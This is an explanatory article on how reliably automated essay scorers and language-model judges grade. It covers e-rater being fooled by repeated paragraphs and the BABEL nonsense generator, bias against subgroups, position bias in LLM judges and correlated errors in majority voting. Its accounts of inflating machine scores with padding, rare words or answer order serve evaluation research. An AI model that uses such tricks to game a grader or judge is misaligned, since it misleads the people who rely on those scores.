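A word count can match human marks because students who write well under time pressure tend to write more. Suppose a teacher gives marks of 2, 3, 4 and 5 to essays of 150, 250, 350 and 450 words. A program that awards one point per 100 words, rounded up, matches every mark and has a QWK of 1. If a fifth student submits a 150-word passage repeated to make 450 words, the program gives that essay a 5 as well.

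Donald Powers and other ETS researchers told writing experts and others how an early version of e-rater worked, then invited them to write essays that it would score higher or lower than they deserved. Of the 30 attempts to get too high a score, 26 succeeded, sometimes by three points or more on a six-point scale. Repeating the same paragraphs was among the most effective methods. Only 10 of the 24 attempts to get too low a score succeeded.

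In the same team's study of ordinary essays, e-rater scored within one point of a human 93% of the time, and pairs of humans scored within one point of each other 99% of the time. On the trick essays, agreement between humans fell only to 92%, but e-rater's agreement with humans fell to about 65%. ETS later added filters that send repetitive essays to a human.

### Nonsense that scored 6 out of 6

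Perelman wanted to show that fooling the software did not take an expert. In 2014 he and three undergraduates wrote the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language (BABEL) Generator, which takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical-looking nonsense full of long, rare words. They based it largely on Attali and Burstein's description of e-rater. Perelman (2020) reports in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that the work took four weeks of weekly meetings and that the essays got high scores from all four scoring programs the team could try.

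One essay informed e-rater that "theatre constitutes both a generous atelier and a scrofulous contradiction". It received a 6, the highest score.

The full results on the project's website (Perelman, in *BABEL Generator*) cover 38 essays that the team submitted to ETS's practice site for the GRE. Sixteen scored 6, eighteen scored 5 and four scored 4. The four that scored 4 were the shortest, at 481 to 536 words, and no essay with fewer than 896 words scored 6. Since all the essays were equally meaningless, length is the obvious explanation for much of the difference, though the team did not vary length on its own.

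ETS confirmed the problem on a larger scale. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, collected 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none as suspicious. A 2016 version, which added features for coherence and grammar, gave many of them a 3, which was still far too high. The scores did not change on a task that required test takers to compare two sources.

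Cahill and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell BABEL essays from genuine ones by their e-rater features. It made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays. The task was easy because BABEL's vocabulary was so unusual that the measure of rare words alone separated the two groups completely. When run on 434,656 essays from real examinations, the classifier flagged 90. For all but one of these, human graders had either given a score of 1 or less or marked the essay as impossible to score. ETS patented the method in 2023.

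Perelman calls the detector "a solution in search of a problem", because nobody can run BABEL in an examination room. Students can memorise long words and pad their sentences, but the detector does not look for that. ETS has some evidence that a few long words usually make no difference to the score. In a study that Cahill and colleagues cite, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80 to 90% of the scores stayed the same. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

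I think both sides are right about different things, because the detector solves the problem it was built for, but the scoring formula still doesn't measure meaning.

Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between the words of an essay. It separated BABEL essays from genuine ones well on four tasks, but the two groups overlapped considerably on the task with two sources. Even a perfect measure of this kind would show only that the words belong together, so an essay in which every claim is false could still pass.

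### Higher scores for test takers from mainland China

Brent Bridgeman and other ETS researchers compared human and e-rater scores on the GRE by gender, ethnicity and country. For most groups the averages were almost identical. The large exception was mainland China, where e-rater scored the issue essay 0.60 standard deviations higher than human graders did, six times the limit in the ETS guidelines. On TOEFL the gap was 0.25, according to *A Few More e-rater Notes* on the test-preparation site TOEFL Resources, which also mentions a smaller gap for Korean test takers.

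An overall comparison can miss a gap like this. If a tenth of test takers get machine scores that are 0.60 standard deviations too high and the rest get correct scores, the average is only 0.06 too high, well within the limit of 0.15.

Perelman suggests that e-rater overlooks errors that Mandarin speakers often make. The classroom version of the software finds only about 40% of mistakes with articles ("a" and "the") and 25% of mistakes with prepositions. But the ETS researchers saw no such gap in Taiwan, where people also speak Mandarin, so missed errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Bridgeman and colleagues proposed that coaching schools in mainland China also contribute by having students memorise long passages for the test. A human grader who recognises such a passage may mark it down as partly off the topic, while e-rater rewards its good grammar and structure. If so, students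 were already using memorised passages to exploit the same weakness that BABEL exposed with nonsense.

Perelman also cites ETS findings that e-rater gave African American test takers lower scores than human graders did, and suggests that the program is much better at spotting non-standard verb forms than missing articles. But *Comparing Human and Automated Essay Scoring for Prospective Graduate Students* (2016) found that human and machine scores were similar for students with and without learning disabilities or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, even though the groups differed in essay length and spelling.

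### What a human grader adds

BABEL's scores came from a practice site with no human grader. On the GRE itself, ETS responded to the gap for China by using e-rater only as a check. One human scores the essay, and that score stands if e-rater's is close enough. Otherwise a second human reads the essay, and only the human scores count toward the final score. If ETS had averaged the human and machine scores, half of the 0.60 gap would have remained in the results. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, report that the check prevented any adverse effect on test takers' scores.

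An ETS experiment supports this defence and shows that agreement can reveal little about bias. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (2014), researchers deliberately biased the program, as if they had trained it on weaker test takers. The share of essays that needed another human reader rose by 5 to 8%, but agreement between the final writing scores also rose, probably because more essays had two human readers.

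Comparing human scores with e-rater's catches a grader's mistake only when e-rater does not make the same one. If a tired grader gives a memorised essay a 5 and e-rater also gives it a 5, nobody reads it again.

Human graders are also a weaker standard than their agreement suggests. Powers and colleagues collected coursework samples from about 1,700 prospective graduate students and had trained graders score them. A single human grader's score on a GRE essay had a correlation of 0.31 with the coursework scores, compared with 0.24 for e-rater. With the grades that the students' own professors had given the coursework, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.12. By these measures, e-rater was at best about as good as a human grader.

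The program was also slightly more consistent. Attali and Burstein compared two essays by each of almost 2,000 school students and found a reliability of 0.59 for e-rater and 0.58 for the average of two human graders. Greater consistency is an advantage if the program measures writing ability, but a student who pads one essay will probably pad the next, which also raises the reliability.

Ramineni and Williamson found a difference in method that helps to explain both BABEL and the memorised passages. Human graders seemed to apply rules with conditions, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. A human can give a nonsensical essay a 1, however elegant its vocabulary. In a weighted sum, strong vocabulary can make up for almost any weakness, and a weakness that no feature measures does not lower the score.

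### Language models as graders, and Texas

Large language models do not need a hand-made list of features, and a teacher can give one the same scoring guide that human graders use. ETS did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, on 13,121 student essays. According to The Hechinger Report, the model's scores averaged 2.8 on a six-point scale, while human experts' scores averaged 3.7. The gap was about a quarter of a point wider for Asian American students.

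Adding 0.9 to every score would bring the averages into line and improve QWK, but Asian American students' scores would still be about a quarter of a point below those the human graders gave. The figures do not show why. The model may have penalised something in their writing, or the human graders may have been generous to it.

Developers can also train a language model on human scores, much as they trained e-rater. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity*, did so with an older model, XLNet, and got strong results on QWK, exact agreement and the difference in averages. They then compared scores across gender, ethnicity and other groups to look for differences that the overall figures do not show. Such comparisons are still not routine. In the first phase of its 2025 validation, the English-language exam board LanguageCert concentrated on stability, consistency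 and the match with the intended construct, and left effects on subgroups for later.

Even a comparison by group uses human scores as its standard, so it cannot show whether a language model's scores depend on the argument or on the polish of the prose. To find out, researchers would have to change one without the other, for example by reversing an essay's logic while keeping its vocabulary, length and grammar the same.

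The question matters more where no human reads the essay. In the spring of 2024, Texas used a scoring program on 9.69 million answers to its state reading and writing tests, from third grade to high school. The program alone scored about 72% of them, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. Of the 24 questions, most called for short answers and eight called for essays.

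Humans scored the remaining answers, and their scores were final. Some had unusual features, such as unfamiliar vocabulary, and the program had low confidence in its scores for others. Texas also sent a random 10% to human graders. This random sample is the most useful safeguard because it can catch answers the program scores confidently but wrongly. The agency used it to compare human and machine scores overall and by student group, and concluded that the scoring was accurate, reliable and fair.

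In September 2023, ETS shortened the GRE by dropping the essay that asked applicants to analyse an argument (Zou, 2023, *GRE general test makes major changes*). That is the kind of writing hardest for such programs to judge. The remaining essay asks applicants for their own opinion.

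## Language models as judges that repeat their own bias

Teachers and exam boards use language models to grade students, and AI developers use them to grade other language models. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. Its prompt usually contains a question, two answers and instructions for comparing them, and it picks the better answer or declares a tie. Some judges score one answer at a time.

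*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the method of using a language model as a judge and argued for it. A request for a travel blog post has no single correct answer, and older software that counts the words shared with a reference text measures quality poorly. People can compare two blog posts, but this is slow and expensive. The researchers compared verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4 with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two humans.

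Besides ranking finished models, developers now use judges to give feedback during training and to label data, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes. A judge's bias can therefore end up in the next model as well as in a score.

### One pair of answers in two orders

Suppose two models answer a question about how to get a coffee stain out of a shirt, and their answers, X and Y, are about equally good. A developer puts X first in the judge's prompt, and the judge picks X. The developer runs the same prompt four more times, and the judge picks X every time, so its test-retest reliability on this pair is perfect. When the developer puts Y first, the judge picks Y.

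The judge picked whichever answer came first. This is position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Repeating the original prompt could not have revealed it, because X came first every time, and a judge that favours X would give the same verdict as one that favours the first answer.

Suppose a judge correctly picks the better answer in 80 of 100 pairs and picks whichever answer is listed first in the other 20, which are close. Two equally good models would each win 40 of the 80 clear pairs. If the developer always lists one model's answers first, that model also wins the 20 close pairs, so it wins 60 to 40 every time the test is run.

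If the developer instead runs every pair in both orders, the judge's verdict changes on 20 of the 100 pairs, a flip rate of 20%. The judge picks whichever option comes first in 120 of the 200 verdicts, or 60%. Researchers often express position bias as the distance between this share and an even split, which here is 0.10.

In an early test, Zheng and colleagues asked language models to judge pairs of very similar answers, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, and Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, did so for only 24%. They proposed counting a win only if the same answer won in both orders.

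### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges from nine providers, using three benchmarks (standard sets of test items). MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons that people have also judged, JudgeBench has 350 items with an objectively correct verdict, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. They set the models' randomness to zero and turned off or limited their built-in reasoning. For 17 of the judges, they repeated the MT-Bench and JudgeBench comparisons three to five times with the answers in both orders.

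The table shows six of the judges. Test-retest reliability and position bias are for MT-Bench.

| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Position bias | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
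| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.935 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had both the highest test-retest reliability and the largest position bias. Its bias of 0.192 means, by the study's formula, that the answer in one position won about 69% of the verdicts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figure was about 63%. A developer who checked only repeatability would have rated these two judges above all the others.

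However, the 69% is hard to reconcile with Qwen's flip rate. In the example with 100 pairs, a flip rate of 20% raised the first position's share from 50% to 60%. Without ties, the bias can be at most half the flip rate, so with a flip rate of 18.9%, one position could win at most about 59% of the verdicts. Ties are the most likely explanation. If the researchers dropped ties before calculating the share, flips would make up a larger fraction of the remaining verdicts. Keeping ties in could make the formula show a bias where there was none. For example, a judge that called 40% of the pairs ties and split the rest evenly would give each position 30% of the verdicts, which the formula would count as a bias of 0.20.

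The flip rate is the safer figure because it just counts changed verdicts. It still supports the study's main point, since Qwen almost always repeated its verdict when nothing changed but gave a different verdict on more than a third of JudgeBench items when the order changed.

Most of the judges had little position bias, with 19 of the 21 below 0.10 and seven at 0.02 or less. Newer or more expensive models were not always less biased. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083, compared with 0.013 for the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini.

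A judge with a small position bias can also change many of its verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict almost as often as Qwen on MT-Bench, but its changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. Some of them were probably random, because its verdicts also varied more when the order stayed the same. Such changes largely average out in a ranking of models, so they do less harm there than in a decision about a single answer.

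### How the favoured position depends on the task

A low position bias on MT-Bench does not guarantee a low one elsewhere. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of 0.041 there, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that the same model strongly preferred the second position when it compared summaries. Of the 908 pairs on which order affected its verdict, it chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 794, and whichever came first in both orders on one. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no bias on MT-Bench, but it had one of the most visible position effects in *Tampered ML* (2026), in which models had to tell an original research design from a copy with a planted flaw.

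The layout of the prompt matters too. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four language models compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. The summaries were close in quality and length, and the models had to pick a winner. Swapping the order of the summaries changed the verdict on 24 to 53% of pairs, depending on the model and the layout.

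The position a judge favored depended largely on where the article was. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders 52 times as often as it chose the second in both orders. When the article came after the summaries, it chose the second in both orders about 3.6 times as often as the first. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article. A developer therefore cannot measure a judge's position bias once and subtract it from every later result.

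*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) provides a similar example from political science. When 493 comparisons were repeated unchanged, the model picked the same winner 98.6% of the time. Swapping the order of the two statements changed the winner in about 9% of cases in each of two studies. The model favoured the second statement in one study and showed almost no preference for either position in the other.

Letting the model reason before it answers may reduce the problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct option in multiple-choice questions from A to B, C and D. The smallest model's accuracy changed by up to 57 percentage points, while models that reasoned at length were almost unaffected. This result may not carry over to judging summaries, because two good summaries may differ very little, whereas a multiple-choice question has one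 correct option. GPT-OSS-120b, one of the four judges that Zarei and colleagues tested, reasoned before giving its verdict and still had a flip rate of 24%, though this was the lowest of the four.

Zarei and colleagues got a larger improvement by allowing the judge to answer "equal" and having it assess each criterion before deciding. Together, these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65%. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched the JudgeBench reference on 47 to 51% of the pairs where their verdict flipped when the order was swapped, which is no better than tossing a coin. They matched it on 60 to 69% of the pairs where the verdict stayed the same. Discarding the verdicts that flip therefore removes many that are no better than chance, but at least three in ten of the remaining verdicts were wrong.

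### Why 85% agreement became a kappa of 0.48

Norman and colleagues also argue that raw agreement with humans makes judges look much better than they are. On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. They state that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48, and attribute the gap to that correction.

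Chance correction cannot produce a gap that large. There are three possible verdicts on MT-Bench (first answer, second answer and tie), and the paper puts chance agreement at about one third. Agreement of 85% then gives

kappa = (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78

A kappa of 0.48 would need agreement of only about 65%.

The rest of the gap appears to come from ties. Norman and colleagues calculate agreement only on comparisons where the human label is not a tie, while their kappa seems to include ties. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with humans on 85% of comparisons when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. With chance agreement of one third, 66% gives a kappa of 0.49, almost exactly the value in question. The match is only approximate evidence, because Zheng and colleagues also counted a verdict as a tie if swapping the order of the answers changed it.

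By this account, including ties lowers agreement from 85% to 66%, and correcting for chance then gives a kappa of 0.49. Each step accounts for roughly half of the gap. Without ties, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.70.

RewardBench offers a check because one answer in each pair is always preferred, so there are no ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 95.6% of the labels. With chance agreement of one half, that gives a kappa of 0.91, close to the 0.90 the study reports, so the chance correction explains nearly all of the gap between raw agreement and kappa. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, although the paper suggests that they raise it and that this makes the gap larger on MT-Bench. Two raters would agree by chance half the time with two equally common labels, but only a third of the time with three.

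Other work finds lower agreement when ties count. *Judging the Judges* (2026) treated a tie as a third verdict on MT-Bench, and its highest kappa was 0.55.

People do no better than a kappa near 0.5 on this benchmark. Two humans agreed on 63% of the comparisons with ties included, which gives a kappa of about 0.45. If a developer only needs the judge to pick winners where people see a clear difference, 85% is a fair measure of its agreement with them. If it has to give a verdict on every pair, 66% is closer, because it will often name a winner where people see none.

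Good agreement on one benchmark is also a weak predictor of agreement on another. When Norman and colleagues ranked the judges by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, whose labels depend on correctness rather than preference.

### Judges that stay steady when the answer gets worse

Besides swapping the order, researchers have tried many other changes that should not affect the verdict, such as adding padding or changing the formatting. A judge that never changes its verdict would pass all these tests, so *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also measures whether judges respond to changes that do matter.

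In one study, seven language models judged whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Suppose the evidence supports the sentence "The treatment may reduce pain in older patients." Moving "in older patients" to the front changes nothing important. Replacing "older patients" with "all patients" widens the claim, and deleting "may" makes it more certain. Either of these last two edits takes the claim beyond the evidence, so a good judge should change its verdict.

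Three people labelled 478 edited sentences without knowing what each edit was meant to do. The researchers kept 246 edits that a majority agreed had made the claim go further and 96 that had not. They dropped two types of edit that added length because the annotators could not agree on whether the meaning had changed. They then calculated two rates:

- Steadiness is the share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same.
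- Responsiveness is the share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes.

The judges averaged 0.945 for steadiness and 0.319 for responsiveness, so their verdicts stayed the same for about two thirds of the changes that mattered. Responsiveness ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, verdicts changed more often when a claim was made wider (0.383) than when it was made more certain (0.262). Removing a cautious word such as "may" changed the verdict least often, only 21% of the time.

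The gap between 0.945 and 0.319 depends partly on the cut-offs the researchers used to turn each judge's graded scores into verdicts. They chose cut-offs that kept steadiness at 0.90 or above, which is reasonable for comparing judges, but more sensitive ones would have caught more of the relevant changes and produced more false reactions. A judge may also have lowered its score slightly without crossing the cut-off. Most of the seven judges were small or inexpensive models, and the test covered only one kind of fault. The results therefore don't give a general rate at which judges miss errors, but they show that a very steady judge can miss most of them.

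Zheng and colleagues had seen a related failure in mathematics. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem first and put its solution in the judging prompt, the failures fell to three.

### Human votes that a surface rule can predict

Chen and colleagues suggest that one reason judges agree so well with published labels, despite missing so much, lies in the labels themselves. They trained simple predictors to identify which of two answers the benchmark labeled as better, a task where guessing would be right half the time. The predictors used only surface features, such as length, punctuation, fragments of words and the number of cautious phrases.

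| Benchmark | Source of the labels | Labels predicted from surface form |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | Which answer the makers designated as better | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Which answer the makers designated as better | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Which answer the makers designated as better | 54.7% |

RewardBench tried to prevent this by controlling for length, so that a preference for longer answers would not help. But the preferred answer is now usually the shorter one, so a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of the pairs. RM-Bench did best because it presents every pair in three different styles.

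GPT-4's 85% agreement with MT-Bench's labels, without ties, is well above the surface rule's 67.4%. Surface form alone therefore does not explain the judge's performance, and agreement with the labels still has some value. But the surface rule gets about halfway from guessing to 85%. As with student essays, people may reward length and polish, or better answers may tend to have more of both. Chen and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

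Evidence is mixed on whether judges themselves favour longer text. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge), but warned that this might not hold with other instructions. Zarei and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 for summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons, though it was typically only 13 or 14 words longer. When they held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57%.

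### Nine judges and about two votes

A panel of judges is more accurate than a single judge only if its members make different errors. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three judges and 90% with nine. If they all make the same errors, a panel of nine is still right only 70% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real panels fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong, calculated the average correlation r between the judges' errors, and used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth:

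effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise this to no more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of items. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Unanimity was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, while independent judges this accurate would almost never be unanimously wrong.

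Repeated votes from one model are even less useful. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports tests in which the same model was asked several times, with enough randomness for its verdicts to vary. On LLMBar, a deliberately tricky benchmark, the correlation between the errors in these repeated verdicts was 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's. By the same formula, five votes with a correlation of 0.95 carry about as much information as 1.04 independent votes.

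The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This small gain is hard to interpret, because independent votes from a judge that is wrong more than half the time would have lowered accuracy to about 43% with five votes. Comparing the panels' predicted and actual accuracy is a better test. On LLMBar, predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, while predictions that allowed for correlation between votes were typically off by 0.8. Panels that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if their votes were independent.

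Panels can still help. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, and the panel beat that average by 4.5 points. It did not meaningfully beat the best judge, which scored 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best judge was clearly ahead of the panel. But developers need reliable labels to identify the best judge, so a panel is a reasonable choice when they have none. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, a panel of 21 judge configurations beat every individual one, even though it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

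In the same study, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family to the panel helped more than adding another prompt. A mixed panel still does not protect against a bias that all its members share. If every judge favours the first answer, the panel will too, so the developer still has to swap the order of the answers.

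### Reliability coefficients that describe the answers

Some researchers have begun to assess judges with coefficients from classical test theory. These coefficients are attractive because they need no correct labels. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that the coefficients may describe the answers being graded more than the judge.

Zhu wrote 210 short science answers, each with a checklist of ten points it might contain. Zhu had decided which points to include, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each point as present or absent, and 180 answers produced usable results. Zhu used these verdicts to calculate KR-20, a version of coefficient alpha for yes-or-no items. KR-20 rises when an answer that contains one point is more likely to contain the others.

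The judge's verdicts gave a KR-20 of 0.5223, and the correct verdicts gave 0.5231. A developer who saw 0.52 might conclude that the judge was unreliable, but a judge that never made a mistake would have scored the same. The coefficient was low because the checklist points had little to do with each other. Their average correlation r was 0.098, and for ten points a standard formula gives

10r / (1 + 9r) = 0.98 / 1.88 = 0.52

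In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at the measured 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. It was lower when the answers were closer in quality, for the same reason that the bathroom scale seemed less reliable among boxers of nearly equal weight.

The judge's recurring errors also raised the coefficient. If Claude had made independent errors at the same rates, KR-20 would have averaged 0.47. Claude's actual errors clustered within questions and answers, so they looked like real differences between the answers and raised KR-20 to 0.52. The near-perfect match with the value for the correct verdicts was therefore partly a coincidence.

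The judge's error rates, measured against the correct verdicts, were far more informative. The judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so it was too lenient. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, and a developer could rewrite those lines. Zhu recommends reporting these rates and calculating any reliability coefficient on the correct verdicts as well as on the judge's.

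### Doubts about the human standard

Zhu constructed the answers and so knew the correct verdicts. For most writing, developers use human ratings as the standard, which Chehbouni and colleagues argue is often a weak one. Their paper questions the assumptions that LLM judges can stand in for human judgment, evaluate capably, work at large scale, and cost little.

Researchers usually validate an LLM judge by its correlation with human ratings, without asking what the ratings measure. A review of 20 years of human evaluation found vague instructions and inconsistent definitions of quality. This problem carries over to LLM judges, as the use of SummEval, a popular set of rated summaries, shows. Its human raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries side by side, and their instructions defined fluency as well-written, grammatical sentences. Later researchers gave LLM judges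 different definitions or none, used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and often showed the judge one summary at a time. A high correlation between the judges' scores and the human ratings does not show that both measure fluency.

The paper also cites evidence that models confuse separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance, and apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the prompt's definition. It is a position paper based on a selective reading of well-known work, so it can't be used to estimate how often judges fail. Its objection to relying on correlation with human judgments is still strong, given how much of the MT-Bench vote can be predicted from surface form.

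### A validation protocol and the faults it misses

Norman and colleagues propose a minimum set of checks before anyone puts a judge to use:

1. Report kappa or a similar coefficient alongside raw agreement, and treat the corrected figure as the main result.
2. Run every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the test at least three times with the randomness set to zero and stored answers disabled.
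4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preference and one on correctness.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, make sure that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

This would have flagged Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it requires little more than the testing many developers already do. Developers should also state whether the first check includes ties, since that choice changed GPT-4's agreement by 19 points.

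The limit of 0.10 is generous. Without ties, a judge just below it could give one position almost 60% of the verdicts, enough to put the weaker of two similar models ahead. The protocol also requires measuring position bias but not the flip rate, so MiniMax M2.7 would pass the second check with a bias of 0.020 despite changing its verdict on 18% of the pairs. None of the five checks involves making an answer worse to see whether the verdict changes.

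## Language models that give the same wrong answer each time

A tumbling-E chart is an eye test for people who cannot read the Latin alphabet. Every symbol on it is a letter E that faces left, right, up or down, and the patient names the direction. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) gave such charts to four commercial AI models through their ordinary chat apps. Each chart had 61 letters, and on four of the charts all 61 faced the same way. These four charts test consistency, because a dependable reader should give the same answer 61 times.

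In its fast mode, Google's Gemini gave a single answer for the whole chart in 96% of those trials. But it got only 43.0% of the letters right over all the E charts, including two with mixed directions. It read the right-facing chart well but scored 11.0% on the left-facing chart, 1.4% on the one facing down and zero on the one facing up. Its average on these four charts, weighted equally, was between 25 and 28%, and guessing would give 25%. Most of its errors were answers of "right", the direction an E normally faces.

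Claude and GPT, also in fast mode, gave uniform answers in 100% of trials, but Claude got 76.3% of the letters right and GPT got 97.0%. Claude scored lower mainly because it read the up-facing chart as facing down. Judged only on consistency, Claude and GPT would have tied, with Gemini close behind.

### How a vote treats scattered and repeated errors

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that uses this variation, called self-consistency. The model works through a problem several times, writing out its reasoning, and the software returns the most common final answer. With 40 attempts per question, the method raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on grade-school mathematics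 problems.

Wang and colleagues stated the assumption behind the method as a hypothesis. Correct lines of reasoning may differ, but they tend to arrive at the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to arrive at different answers. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, and a model gets it in three of eight attempts:

| Errors | Eight answers | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 12, 12, 12, 8, 9, 10, 14, 15 | 12, with three votes |
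| Repeated | 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 15, with five votes |

In both rows, five of the model's eight answers are wrong. The right answer still wins the vote when the wrong answers are scattered. But when all five wrong answers are 15, 15 wins with five votes, more than the three the right answer received in the other row.

When a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking a majority vote over more attempts makes the result worse. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and the model answers 12 with probability 3/8 and 15 otherwise. One attempt is right 37.5% of the time, a majority vote of nine attempts is right about 22% of the time, and a vote of 101 is right less than 1% of the time. Voting reduces the variance but not the bias, as averaging did for the bathroom scale.

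In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) compared a vote of 64 attempts with a single attempt for two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The vote was less likely to be right than a single attempt on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the losses were smaller on average than the gains. If a model gets a question right on one attempt in ten and the vote always gets it wrong, voting lowers accuracy on that question by only 10 points, whereas the largest gains were 66 and 70 points.

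The example with 12 and 15 treats each attempt as an independent draw from a fixed set of probabilities. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether real wrong majorities arise this way. They used some of a model's runs to estimate how often it chose each answer to a question, simulated independent votes with those probabilities, and compared the simulated votes with the model's other runs. For five models with downloadable weights, the simulation reproduced almost all the agreement behind wrong majorities, which means that these models had a stable preference for a wrong answer.

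For OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81 to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59 to 78% on competition mathematics. The rest may not be due to the model, because the GPT-4.1 data came from many people who each wrote their own prompts.

### Why most errors were among the consistent answers

Developers also use agreement as a measure of confidence, for example to decide which answers a person should check. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) measured how many errors this method would miss. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 200 questions from each of four financial datasets. Three of the datasets consist of professional exam questions, and the fourth, FinQA, requires calculations from financial tables.

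The researchers altered each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, paraphrasing, translating or adding irrelevant text, and made three variants for each kind of change. They scored agreement among the answers to the original and its three variants on a scale from 0 to 1, and called a score of 0.8 or more consistent. Each combination of question, kind of change and test configuration counted as one observation, for a total of 23,170.

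| | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

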